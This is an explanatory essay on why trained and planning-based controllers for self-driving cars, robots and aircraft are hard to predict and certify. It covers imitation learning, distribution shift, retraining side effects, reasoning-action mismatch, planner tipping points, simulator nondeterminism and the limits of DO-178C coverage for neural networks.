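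Counting errors works better for choices such as whether to brake than for steering, where the copy is nearly always off by a fraction of a degree. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for actions like steering, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that look benign. If a deviation grows by 5% per step, one centimetre becomes 1.3 metres after 100 steps. The paper also shows that plain copying avoids this build-up when the expert data is sufficiently spread out, so a developer might do better with drivers who wander a little. But if the machine itself can be unstable, the error still grows exponentially in the worst case for any method that learns only from recordings.

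### Corrections where the copy goes wrong

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The expert drives first, and the developer trains a model to copy him. Then the model drives, and the expert supplies the action he would have taken in each situation it reached, including those its errors led to. The developer adds these corrections to the old data, trains a new model on all of it, and repeats the process, finally keeping the model that performs best in validation.

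They tested this on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. Ordinary copying did not improve with more laps from the human expert, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, which added one lap of data per round, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In *Super Mario Bros.*, programs trained by ordinary copying often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert program always jumped from further back and so never demonstrated what to do when pressed against a wall.

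DAgger can lower the bound on the extra cost from εT² to uTε, plus a constant that does not grow with T. Here ε is the error rate in the situations the copies reach, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert then takes over. With u = 1, ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the part that grows with T is 0.1. On the cliff road even the expert cannot undo the first error, so u can be as large as 100 and that part can reach 10, the same as εT².

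The guarantee depends on several other assumptions:

- An expert must be available to label the copy's situations, and must know the right action there. Naming the correct steering angle for a picture is harder than steering, because the expert does not feel the car respond.
- Some version of the network must be able to match the expert across all the collected situations. These are more varied than the expert's own, so ε may well be higher than it was on the original recordings.
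- The proof relies on a mathematical condition on the training loss (strong convexity) that deep networks generally do not meet. In the kart experiment, the controller was linear.
- Somebody has to let bad copies drive. That is harmless in a game, but on a road it takes a simulator or a safety driver, and a safety driver who intervenes early keeps the copy out of the situations where it most needs corrections.

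DAgger also covers only the situations that arise while the developer is collecting corrections, and the world may change afterwards.

### When the road differs from the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. The working-group paper by Alexander and colleagues distinguishes three kinds. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, prior probability shift is a change in how common the different outcomes are, and concept shift is a change in how inputs relate to outcomes.

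In an invented example, a network is trained to estimate whether a pedestrian at the kerb is about to cross. In the training recordings, 5% of these pedestrians crossed. Of those who crossed, 80% had leaned forward, compared with 10% of those who stayed. A pedestrian who leaned forward therefore had about a 30% chance of crossing.

Winter causes covariate shift. People wear thick coats and carry umbrellas, so they look different from the “people” in the training images and the network may misread them, although they cross as often as before and a lean predicts crossing as well as it did. The crowd outside a stadium after a match causes prior probability shift, because 40% of the people at the kerb cross. People who cross and people who don't each lean as often as before, but a lean now means an 84% chance of crossing, while the network still estimates 30%. Concept shift occurs when the city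 gives pedestrians priority at every junction, and people who want to cross just walk instead of leaning out to look for a gap. The network then relies on a sign that no longer indicates that someone will cross.

A fleet can detect the coats from its pictures alone, but it can detect the change in crossing habits only if somebody records who actually crossed. Alexander and colleagues wrote in 2018 that techniques exist for detecting all three kinds of change, but that engineers still had to work out how to apply them adequately where safety is at stake. They thought this problem was close to solved for a medical scanner, which works under much more controlled conditions than a car.

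*Fail2Drive* (2026) measured the effect of such changes on seven recent driving models in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The test has 100 pairs of routes, which average 219 metres in length, according to *BLUE* (2026), which uses the same test. Both routes in a pair have the same road, starting points, traffic conditions and goal, but one contains a standard situation and the other an unusual change, such as an unfamiliar obstacle, an animal crossing or a completely blocked road. Any consistent difference in performance should therefore come from the change. The models' success rate fell by an average of 22.8% on the changed routes.

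This design is better than testing on hard roads because it separates difficulty from novelty. The figure comes from short routes in one simulator, so it should not be applied to commercial fleets. It is also an average over 17 kinds of situation, so a developer can't use it to predict how her car will respond to a different kind.

Many driving tests are open-loop, meaning that the model only proposes paths for recorded situations. In a closed-loop test, the model's actions affect what it sees next. *LaWanle* (2026) explains that even NAVSIM, a popular benchmark that simulates the outcome of each proposed path, never shows a model a view that its own plan produced. Open-loop scores still give some information about closed-loop driving. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) ranked vision-language models on three levels of open-loop tasks and again on closed-loop driving. The rank correlations with closed-loop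 driving (where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation) were 0.66 for recognising what is in the scene, 0.60 for putting the scene together and 0.42 for higher-level reasoning. A developer could reasonably use such tests to discard weak models, but not to forecast how a good one will drive.

### What retraining disturbs

Engineers can often fix a bad behaviour in a hand-written program by changing the line responsible, but in a trained network the same weights contribute to many behaviours.

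Suppose a car has a simple controller that adds up weights for the features it detects and brakes if the total exceeds 0.5. A drifting plastic bag is small, moving and close to the ground, and scores 0.9, so the car brakes needlessly. The developer retrains the controller to score 0.3 for the bag, and the training program lowers each of the three weights by 0.2. A toddler running into the road is upright, but she is also small and moving, so two of the lowered weights count towards her score, which drops from 0.8 to 0.4. The car no longer brakes for her, even though the developer retrained it only on the bag.

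Developers reduce this risk by mixing old examples in with the new ones, as DAgger does, and by rerunning old tests after each change. Both methods protect only the behaviours that somebody remembered to include in the examples or tests.

*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives a measured example. A vision-language-action model takes pictures and text as input and outputs a driving path, often with written reasoning. The study tested several stages of one such model, AutoVLA, in a target scenario where the car had to get past a point of conflict, and in a paired control scenario to check normal driving. "Safe passage" means the car cleared the point of conflict without an event that ended the run.

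| Stage of AutoVLA | Safe passage, target | Progress, target | Progress, control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.595 | 0.827 | 0.948 |
| After open-loop training | 0.227 | 0.741 | 0.978 |
| After closed-loop training, round 1 | 0.687 | 0.793 | 0.857 |
| After closed-loop training, round 2 | 0.785 | 0.873 | 0.915 |

Open-loop training slightly improved progress in the control scenario, but safe passage in the target scenario fell by more than half. A developer who checked only progress in the control scenario would have approved the update. Closed-loop training then repaired the target behaviour but somewhat reduced progress in the control scenario. In another model, ReCogDrive, closed-loop training instead raised progress in the control scenario from 0.788 to 0.954. The study concludes that the repairs largely preserved normal driving, which seems fair for these scenarios,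 but nobody could have predicted the size or direction of the side effects from the training data.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found another kind of side effect. It tested models on causal questions about street scenes, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. In each of four matched pairs, the model trained for driving scored lower than the general-purpose model with the same language component, by 2 to 34 percentage points. Two driving models with the same language component differed by nine points, which Chembu and colleagues attribute to the rewards used in training. The largest losses occurred with rewards that tied the reasoning to familiar driving paths. Four pairs are too few to confirm that explanation, but the losses are large enough to matter.

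### Whether the reasoning text foretells the action

Some driving models write out their reasoning before they output a path, for example that the car should slow down because a pedestrian is near the kerb. If the text determined the path, a developer could read what the car was about to do and why.

The most direct test is to change the text and see whether the path changes. Song and colleagues replaced the driving decision in their model's text with an incompatible one from another scene, then let the model continue. Its closed-loop score fell only from 92.4 to 92.2. They also mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded movement, so that a merge from one side looked like a merge from the other. In every output they inspected, the text contained correct reasons for going in one direction, but the path went in the other.

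Chembu and colleagues made a similar swap in a model called Alpamayo 1.5, using texts that recommended conflicting behaviour. The model's path stayed the same, but they tested only one scene. They also compared 13 models and found practically no correlation (r = −0.1) between correct answers about causes and accurate paths. This evidence is limited, because a comparison across models does not show whether a given model's text matches its own driving.

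Other researchers found the opposite for the same model, Alpamayo 1.5. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) used the VLADriveBench benchmark to intervene on the reasoning of several models in the CARLA simulator. It reports that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning affected its actions, while Orion's did not. A simulator benchmark probably deserves more weight than one scene, so the disconnect between reasoning and action is unlikely to be universal. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) adds that existing driving evaluations do not directly test whether the meaning of the reasoning text explains the vehicle's path.

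For now, the text does not reliably predict what these models will do. A developer who wants to use it for prediction has to test whether it matches each model's behaviour, and test again after each retraining.

### Frozen controllers and controllers that keep learning

Most of the controllers described so far are frozen when training ends. A frozen controller is deterministic, so a test result stays true of the network the developer tested. She still does not know what the network will do with inputs she has not tried, or how long the world will keep resembling the training data. Every vehicle that runs the same frozen network also has the same flaws. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US research workshop, observes that one bad driver does less harm than a fleet choosing unsafe actions because of one fault.

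A controller that keeps learning in use could adapt to the winter coats and the new crossing law. Bragg and Habli think such a system might reduce risk in ways that people could not have predicted, but they also point out that it may make different decisions tomorrow from those it makes today. Suppose the warehouse robot starts with a clearance of one metre and, to save time, reduces it by a centimetre after each week without contact. After a year it passes workers at 48 centimetres, although nobody has changed its software and the January test report still lists one metre.

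To predict a robot that keeps learning in use, the developer would need to know what it will experience as well as how it learns. If a hundred robots learn separately, she soon has a hundred different controllers, and she learns less and less about the others by testing one. If the robots share what they learn, a misleading lesson from one building can spread to all of them. They also learn by making mistakes, and a mistake that would harm nobody in a simulator may injure someone in a corridor. These problems give regulators good reason to be cautious, and they have mostly excluded learning in operation.

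In many fleets, the controller does not learn while driving, but the company collects data, retrains it and installs a new version every few weeks. Between updates, the developer can replay and test a fixed network. Each update replaces that network with one that may respond differently, even on a street the old one had driven many times.

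## How planning produces actions that nobody foresaw

A developer who wants to avoid the opacity of a trained network can write a planner for a self-driving car instead. She can read every line of it, including the list of manoeuvres, the limits the car must respect and the penalty for each second of delay. The car can still surprise her because the code specifies only how to compare actions, and the numbers used in the comparison do not exist until the car is on the road.

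Older safety-critical software mostly avoided this problem because its designers hard-coded the decisions as rules (Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid, 2022, *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*). An autonomous system instead works out the best action from its own understanding of its surroundings.

### From sensor readings to a manoeuvre

A self-driving car's planning software repeats the same steps several times a second. It uses sensor readings to estimate the scene, including the positions and speeds of other vehicles and people. It predicts what each of them might do next, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. It then generates candidate plans for the car, usually covering the next few seconds, and scores each one. The car carries out the start of the plan with the best score, and the software begins again with new readings.

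*Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system, built by the British company Five. Its planner rules out any plan that breaks a hard constraint, such as staying on the road or not hitting anyone. It then ranks the remaining plans by soft constraints, such as making steady progress without jerky steering.

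If a plan covers eight seconds and the software replaces it every tenth of a second, the car carries out only the first tenth of a second of each plan. An engineer watching the current plan on a screen would know what the car was about to do, but the remaining 7.9 seconds of the plan could still change.

The cost of a plan is also only an estimate, because planners calculate it from an internal model of the world projected into a very uncertain future (Pinto, 2023, *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems*). Osborne and colleagues therefore analyse each option under every combination of the real state of the world and the state recorded in the system's model. Their example is a passenger shuttle that can either enter a roundabout or wait. Entering is dangerous if there is a cyclist the shuttle has not detected, and braking suddenly for a cyclist who isn't there may cause a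 rear-end collision. Two options and one yes-or-no feature, such as whether a cyclist is present, give eight combinations to consider, and ten such features give about two million.

Some planners respond to objects that no sensor has detected. One of Five's methods tracks how other vehicles behave, and when a driver's behaviour makes sense only if something is hidden behind a lorry, the software raises its estimate of the probability that something is there. Hawasly and colleagues report that this reduced collisions in simulated driving. A careful driver makes roughly the same inference, but a passenger who had not noticed the other driver would not know why the car was slowing down.

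### A small change in an estimate

Suppose a car is following a slow van, and its planner chooses whichever of two options has the lower penalty. In this example, which uses invented figures, staying in the lane has a penalty of 5.0 and overtaking has a penalty of 4.0 + 20*p*, where *p* is the estimated chance that the driver in the next lane will speed up. The two penalties are equal at *p* = 0.05. If the estimate is 0.049, the penalty for overtaking is 4.98 and the car pulls out, but if the estimate is 0.051, the penalty is 5.02 and the car stays behind the van.

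The cost of overtaking has changed by only 0.04, and no one in the next lane can see the difference between 0.049 and 0.051, but the action has changed completely. The planner carries out whichever plan has the lowest cost, however small the margin, so a smooth change in costs can produce a sudden change in action.

The developer can calculate the tipping point in advance, but she doesn't know which side of it the estimate will fall on when the car meets a new driver. The tipping point also moves. If the van slows down and the cost of staying behind it rises to 5.4, the car will overtake at any *p* below 0.07. A real cost function may have dozens of terms, and a change in any of them can shift the tipping points for the others, both in overtaking a van and in choosing a freeway lane.

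Most choices are not this close. Suppose *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, and an observer who knows the cost function can estimate *p* to within 0.005 of the planner's value. She can be wrong only when the planner's value lies between 0.045 and 0.055, which happens 5% of the time, so she predicts at least 95% of the choices correctly. The uncertain range is much wider for a peer, who has neither the cost function nor the estimate.

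Replanning creates a further problem near the tipping point. If successive estimates are 0.049, 0.051 and 0.048, the car may start to pull out, return and start again. Engineers can prevent this by adding a penalty for changing the plan. With a penalty of 0.5, a car in its lane starts to overtake only if *p* falls below 0.025, and a car that has started gives up only if *p* rises above 0.075. This makes the driving steadier, but when *p* is between those two values, the car's action depends on what it was already doing, so an observer also needs to know its recent history to predict it.

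Waymo cars drove past stopped school buses after an update to their prediction software. They may have crossed a tipping point like this, although a fixed rule could have caused the same behavior.

### Too many futures to check

The developer might try to find the surprises by checking every plan the car could make. Suppose the car chooses one of five manoeuvres each second (keep going, speed up, slow down, move left or move right) and plans eight seconds ahead. That gives 5⁸, or 390,625, possible plans.

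How well each plan scores depends on what the neighbours do. Three neighbours with three options each per second can combine them in 27 ways each second, and in 27⁸, or about 280 billion, ways over eight seconds. Multiplying that by the number of the car's own plans gives about 10¹⁷ cases. A computer that checked a billion cases a second would need about three and a half years. A fourth neighbour would multiply the number of cases by 6,561.

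Crowds produce the same kind of growth. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (Trautman, 2017) considers planners that randomly sample what the robot and the people around it might jointly do. The number of samples these planners need grows in proportion to 2^(2*nT), where *n* is the number of people and *T* is the number of steps ahead. At eight steps, each additional person multiplies the number of samples by 65,536.

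No planner checks all these cases. Another of Five's systems simulates possible futures as sequences of longer manoeuvres instead of second-by-second choices. If each manoeuvre in the invented example lasted four seconds, there would be only two decisions, and the 10¹⁷ cases would shrink to 18,225. This makes planning practical, but it rules out any plan in which the car switches manoeuvre after two seconds. To predict what the car will do, an observer would need to know which plans the software leaves out as well as how it scores the rest.

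### What the complexity proof covers

*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) analyses how hard it is to solve a simple kind of planning problem. Each problem has a list of true-or-false conditions, a starting state, some goals and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the planner can use it, and postconditions, which it makes true or false. For example, opening a door might require that the robot is at the door and has a free hand.

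Bylander proves that deciding whether any plan reaches the goals is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has at most two preconditions and two postconditions. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, though the time may grow much faster. *Time and Space Bounds for Planning* gives the same classification for finding the lowest-cost plan.

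The proof translates computer programs into planning problems. Each step that a memory-limited program can take becomes an action, and a plan exists only if the program reaches a certain result. A quick method that could always determine whether a plan exists could therefore determine how any such program ends. Nearly all computer scientists think no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

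This worst-case result shows that, if the usual assumption is right, no method can solve every planning problem of this kind in polynomial time. It does not show that the problems a car meets on an ordinary street are hard, and Bylander explicitly leaves aside heuristic methods that solve most cases efficiently. Some restricted versions are easy, such as those in which actions have no preconditions. The exact difficulty of other simple versions is still unsettled. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS_1^1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) examines one of these, in which each action has one precondition and one effect.

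Driving is also easier than Bylander's problem because a car's planner looks only a few seconds ahead, can usually fall back on braking, and needs a good plan but doesn't have to prove that it is the best. The theorem is therefore a weak argument that driverless cars are unpredictable, though it gives better reason to doubt that a general tool could quickly predict what any planner will do in any situation.

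### Deadlines and processors

A self-driving car's planner has to choose a plan before the car has moved far. Suppose it has 100 milliseconds and takes one millisecond to score each plan, so it can score 100 plans. If another program takes a fifth of the processor's time, it can score only 80. If the best-scoring plan was 93rd on the list, the planner won't reach it, and the car will do something different even though the code and the street are the same.

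Many planners start from a rough path and improve it step by step. Hawasly and colleagues warn that the result depends on the starting path, is often only the best among similar paths, and may not be ready in time. If a lorry is blocking the road and the starting path goes round it on the left, the planner will probably find a good path on the left, even if a path on the right would be better.

To deal with this, Five's engineers first solved a simplified version of the problem and used the solution as the starting path. The extra step improved the results but took too long for fast traffic. They therefore trained a neural network to imitate the slow planner, using DAgger in the CARLA simulator, and let a quick optimiser correct the network's output. They found the test results very encouraging, but the system cannot guarantee that a path meets every requirement if the optimiser runs out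 of time. The planner's action now depends partly on a trained network, which brings back some of the opacity that the developer wanted to avoid.

Parallel processing can cause tiny differences too, because computers round numbers and the order of a calculation can affect its last digit. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) stress in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* that rounding is perfectly repeatable if the order stays the same. When several processors share the work, the order may change from run to run.

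Such a difference matters only if two plans are almost exactly tied. The warehouse robot could face a tie if the worker stood in the middle of the corridor and looked likely to stay for ten seconds. Waiting would cost 10, and passing on either side would cost 7.5. The choice of side would then depend on a rounding error or on which option came first in the computer's memory. Chance and colleagues describe a similar problem in A*, a common route-finding method in which an untracked change elsewhere in the computer can alter how the search breaks ties, and therefore which of several equally good routes it returns.

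### Running the same test a thousand times

Developers normally use simulators to find out what a planner will do, and they need a repeated test to give the same result. Chance and colleagues checked whether CARLA, a simulator that runs on a video-game engine, gives repeatable results. They set up six scenes at a T-junction, fixed the routes of the vehicles and pedestrians in advance, and ran each scene 1,000 times. They also varied how busy the computer was, from no extra load to about 95%.

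They chose one centimetre as the largest acceptable variation in position. The table gives the largest standard deviation across repeated runs for any vehicle or pedestrian at any moment.

| Scene | All results | Load up to 75%, before any collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two vehicles, collision | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two vehicles and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
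| Two vehicles and a pedestrian, collision | 59 cm | practically 0 |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Most of the variation came from collisions and from a heavily loaded computer. In one scene, the movement of a car not involved in the collision began to vary about five seconds after it. Giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced the variation but did not remove it.

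The differences can also be rare. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and the other three differed by more than about ten centimetres. If that rate holds, a developer who repeats a test 100 times has a 74% chance of seeing no such difference.

These numbers come from one desktop computer and an old version of CARLA, and Chance and colleagues warn against applying them directly to other systems. They also recommend stopping each test at the first collision and keeping the load below 75%, which brought every scene within the limit. But their vehicles followed fixed routes. A planner that chooses its own route could turn a three-centimetre difference into a different manoeuvre if it was already close to choosing differently. A developer who reruns a failed test and sees it pass may wrongly conclude that she has fixed the fault.

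### The robot that finds no safe path

A planner can also produce a bad action when its computer works perfectly and no two plans are closely matched. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot problem". When a crowd becomes complicated enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours, even though a person could usually walk through.

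Uncertainty about where people will go is part of the cause. Suppose a robot treats each person as a circle with a radius of 25 centimetres, and adds 30 centimetres to the radius for every second it looks ahead. Four seconds ahead, each circle covers about 6.6 square metres. With one person for every four square metres of floor, the circles overlap so much that they leave few gaps.

Better predictions would shrink the circles, and many researchers have tried to improve them. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that better predictions cannot solve the problem, because a robot may freeze even if it knows everyone's path exactly. If three people walk side by side down the three-metre corridor with half a metre free on each side, the robot, which is 0.8 metres wide, cannot get past them. They could give it a metre by moving towards one wall, as most people would for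 a colleague with a trolley, but the planner does not find this solution because it treats their paths as fixed.

Trautman instead predicts everyone's path together, including the robot's. His method starts with the paths each person is likely to take alone. It then lowers the probability of any combination in which two people, or a person and the robot, come too close. The robot follows its path from the most probable combination, in which everyone usually gives way a little.

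In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested cooperative planning in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, where a robot had to cover six metres between the pizza counter and the buffet. An operator stopped the robot, and the run counted as unsafe, if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. A planner that predicted each person's movement separately was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs, compared with 19% of 108 runs for the best cooperative planner.

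The planner without cooperation often crept along the walls instead of freezing, because it could not find a path through the crowd. Its steering was too imprecise to avoid hitting the walls. No one had designed the robot to follow walls, and the behaviour came from a reasonable cost function combined with a wrong assumption about people.

The team also tested a simpler planner that could only drive straight ahead or slow down. It was always safe and easy to predict, but it made no progress above 0.55 people per square metre. The cooperative planner handled denser crowds, but it too failed consistently above 0.8 people per square metre.

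The difference between 63% and 19% is large enough to be convincing for this cafeteria. It is weaker evidence about roads, because the robot was slow, an operator stayed within a few metres of it, and the people around it risked little by not moving out of its way.

### Planning for people who react

Cars have a similar problem when they merge into heavy traffic. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, argue that treating other drivers as moving obstacles is physically safe but leads to defensive driving that is hard to understand. Their planner instead includes a model of how a driver will respond to the car's actions. The model assumes that the driver acts roughly in her own interest, and the researchers learn what she values from data.

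In tests, the car inched forward at a crossing to see whether it could go, and sometimes reversed so that the other driver would go first. Nobody had programmed either signal. The planner chose these movements because they changed what the driver was likely to do, which improved the plan's score. The car could also move to learn something, such as whether a driver was paying attention. Such a movement may look pointless to anyone who assumes the car is only trying to get somewhere.

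Sadigh and colleagues found that this planner was more efficient than one that treated drivers as obstacles, and their user studies supported the approach. Human drivers also inch forward, so other road users may sometimes understand a car that does this better than one that waits.

For a developer, however, the car's action is now harder to predict, because it depends on the car's estimate of what the driver behind expects it to do. Suppose the planner assigns a penalty of 6 to waiting to merge, and a penalty for edging into the lane of 2 if the driver yields and 12 if she doesn't. (These figures are also invented.) Edging in has the lower expected penalty if the chance that she yields is above 60%. Suppose also that the planner's model gives a 90% chance of yielding if she expects the car to keep coming, and 20% if she expects it to back off. The car should then edge in only if the chance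 that she expects it to keep coming is above about 57%, so it waits if it estimates that chance at 55% and edges in if it estimates 60%.

Neither the developer nor the car can observe the driver's expectation, and the driver can't see the car's estimate of it. Her expectation may also depend on what she thinks the car has concluded about her, so in principle the car and the driver could keep reasoning about each other. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes a common way to stop this, by modeling the encounter as a leader-follower game in which the planner assumes that the car moves first and the driver then responds. This makes the calculation manageable, but real drivers also act on what they expect the car to do next.

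People may respond in ways that no such model includes. In the cafeteria, the cooperative robot turned on the spot to look for a clear path whenever someone blocked its way. One man noticed this and kept stepping in front of it to keep it turning. On the road, a driver who learns that these cars back off when she speeds up has a reason to speed up every time. A planner that still uses a model of last year's drivers will then overestimate how often people yield.

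## Why the usual certification evidence does not fit a trained controller

The certification analyst usually starts after the developer has done most of the work, and depends on the evidence the developer provides. Most of the rules for this evidence date from when people wrote all safety-critical software line by line. A developer who has trained a network can often still produce the required documents, but the analyst learns much less from them.

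### Who approves what

An aircraft manufacturer needs a type certificate, which is an authority's approval of a design. In the United States, the applicant must show that the design complies with the applicable requirements, a duty that the FAA's *N 8110.120* cites from federal regulations. The FAA then decides whether the design complies. Equipment suppliers can get separate approval for a single device under a technical standard order (TSO).

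American carmakers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards. NHTSA does not approve the design before sale, but it investigates defects afterwards and can order recalls. The standards mostly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and contain little about how software should drive. This is partly why so much of the public evidence on Waymo's faults comes from recall filings, which the company made after the cars were in service.

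A driverless-taxi company may also need permission from a state. California requires separate permits for testing and deployment, and a company needs another from the state's Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. European countries, Japan and many others use type approval, in which an authority checks a type of vehicle against UN regulations before anyone sells it. Other countries that apply the same regulation accept the result.

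Aviation has the most detailed rules for evidence about software, so the problems with certifying a trained controller are easiest to see there.

### From requirement to test

Aviation authorities around the world use the DO-178C standard to evaluate airborne software. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes how manufacturers and their suppliers produce the evidence, accredited evaluators check it at four stages of development, and the authority oversees the evaluators.

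The amount of evidence required depends on the worst effect a failure could have. A safety assessment assigns each piece of software a design assurance level from A to E.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | Every statement and every outcome of each decision, with each condition shown to matter by itself |
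| B | Hazardous | Every statement and every outcome of each decision |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor, such as slightly more work for the crew | No requirement |
| E | None, as with passenger entertainment | No requirement |

For levels A to C, the developer must write high-level requirements for what the software must do, then break them down into low-level requirements that a programmer can turn directly into code. Each piece of code must trace back to a low-level requirement, and nearly every low-level requirement must trace back to a high-level one. The developer then writes tests from the requirements, runs them, and measures which parts of the code they exercised, known as structural coverage.

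The main use of coverage is to find code that nobody asked for, rather than to measure how thorough the tests are. An invented example is a program that recommends a cruising altitude from the aircraft's mass. The program must recommend 39,000 feet at 60 tonnes and 200 feet less for each further tonne, up to 70 tonnes. The programmer has also left in an instruction from an old experiment, which adds 2,000 feet if the mass is between 64.5 and 65.5 tonnes.

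The developer tests the program at 60, 62, 64, 66, 68 and 70 tonnes, and it gives the right altitude every time. She can still find the fault from the coverage report, because it shows that none of the six tests ran the line that adds 2,000 feet. She then has to identify the requirement that line serves. If there is none, she deletes the line, unless the aircraft needs it, in which case she has found a missing requirement.

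### A network of thirteen numbers

Suppose she trains a small neural network with four units to do the same job. Each unit multiplies the aircraft's mass by a number (here always 1), subtracts a threshold, and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. The network multiplies each output by another number, adds up the four products and adds 39,000. Training sets thirteen numbers: the four that multiply the mass, the four thresholds, the four that multiply the outputs, and the 39,000.

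| Unit | Threshold | Multiplier | At 62 tonnes | At 65 tonnes | At 66 tonnes | At 70 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | −200 | −400 | −1,000 | −1,200 | −2,000 |
| 2 | 64.5 | 4,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 22,000 |
| 3 | 65 | −8,000 | 0 | 0 | −8,000 | −40,000 |
| 4 | 65.5 | 4,000 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| Recommended altitude (feet) | | | 38,600 | 40,000 | 37,800 | 37,000 |
| Required altitude (feet) | | | 38,600 | 38,000 | 37,800 | 37,000 |

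The network passes the same six tests and has the same fault at 65 tonnes, but this time coverage does not expose it. The code is a loop that does the same arithmetic for every unit and then adds up the results, so a single test at 62 tonnes runs every line. That test also covers both outcomes of the comparison with zero, because the mass is above the first unit's threshold and below those of the other three. It therefore gives 100% coverage by the measures for all three upper levels, and the network returns the correct altitude. The same thing happens with a network of fifty million weights, where the loop runs for longer. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test case can give full coverage of any neural network, and that coverage therefore no longer distinguishes good testing from bad.

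Tracing code to requirements doesn't work either. The multiplier of 4,000 in unit 2 causes the error at 65 tonnes, so the developer might treat it like the stray instruction and set it to zero. That corrects the advice at 65 tonnes but lowers the advice at 70 tonnes from 37,000 feet to 15,000. Correct advice at 70 tonnes depends on the same multiplier that causes the error at 65, so there is no useful way to say which requirement the multiplier meets.

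She could declare the thirteen numbers to be the low-level requirements. The code would then trace to them perfectly, and she could test whether the program does the arithmetic correctly. But she still couldn't trace the numbers to the high-level requirements, because nobody can show how the number 4,000 follows from a requirement about altitude.

*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) reports an attempt to meet the objectives of DO-178C, one by one, for a real network that recognises airport signs. Some of the work was conventional, such as peer-reviewing written requirements for the system, its components and its data. However, a "traceability issue" affected the objective of tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones. The team also had no relevant measure of how fully its tests covered the network, and it left out structural coverage of the code because the figure would not have been representative.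 The paper's title still calls the system certifiable at level C, which can be true only if an authority accepts other evidence for the affected objectives.

### What the missing evidence was for

Darren Cofer, who works on certification at Collins Aerospace, is one of the three engineers who wrote the paper by Bezzecchi and colleagues. In his slides for a talk, *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), he describes the usual traceability objectives as irrelevant to neural networks, because no weight or line of code represents a design choice made to meet a requirement. He adds that coverage cannot reveal unintended behaviour, missing requirements or insufficient data. The analyst therefore cannot show that training has introduced no objectionable behaviour.

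Cofer looks for such behaviour in the gaps between training examples, in the response to small disturbances, and near the edge of the operational design domain (ODD). The altitude network shows it in all three places. It is wrong at 65 tonnes, between two test points. When the weight increases from 64.5 to 64.6 tonnes, the altitude it recommends rises by 380 feet instead of falling by 20. At 71 tonnes, just outside the stated range, it still returns an altitude, although nobody has specified what that altitude should be.

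This also happens in networks that engineers mean to use. Cofer describes a Boeing collision-avoidance network that correctly turned the aircraft away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction. A formal analysis found that it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

Not everyone thinks an analyst needs to look inside the network. Kyle Ford, also of Collins Aerospace, told a conference panel that engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, however it is implemented. He argued that a pilot only cares that it works and that it gives a warning if it fails. The panel's moderator, Wes Ryan, who spent twenty years at the FAA, said the challenge is proving predictability rather than performance. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports both remarks.

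DO-178C has objectives about the inside of a program because tests of behaviour sample so few of the possible inputs. Six tests of the altitude program missed its fault, but reading the code revealed it. Ford's position is attractive because it treats all technologies alike, but if inspecting the inside of a network cannot provide that second check, testing its behaviour in the same way as before leaves the analyst with weaker evidence than he had for ordinary software. He then needs either a replacement for the second check or a use where he can do without one.

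### Learning assurance

In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledges that it may be difficult to describe a trained system's behaviour fully by breaking down requirements. EASA is trying to replace this method with learning assurance, a set of planned activities meant to show that the developer has found and corrected the errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough on inputs not used in training.

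For the altitude network, the work would go roughly as follows.

1. The developer states the ODD, here masses from 60 to 70 tonnes.
2. She writes requirements for the data, such as one example for every tenth of a tonne with the altitude correct to within 20 feet, and checks that the data meets them.
3. She keeps the training data separate from the data for the final test, and measures the model's performance on the latter.
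4. She estimates a limit on how much worse the model may do on new inputs than on the examples.
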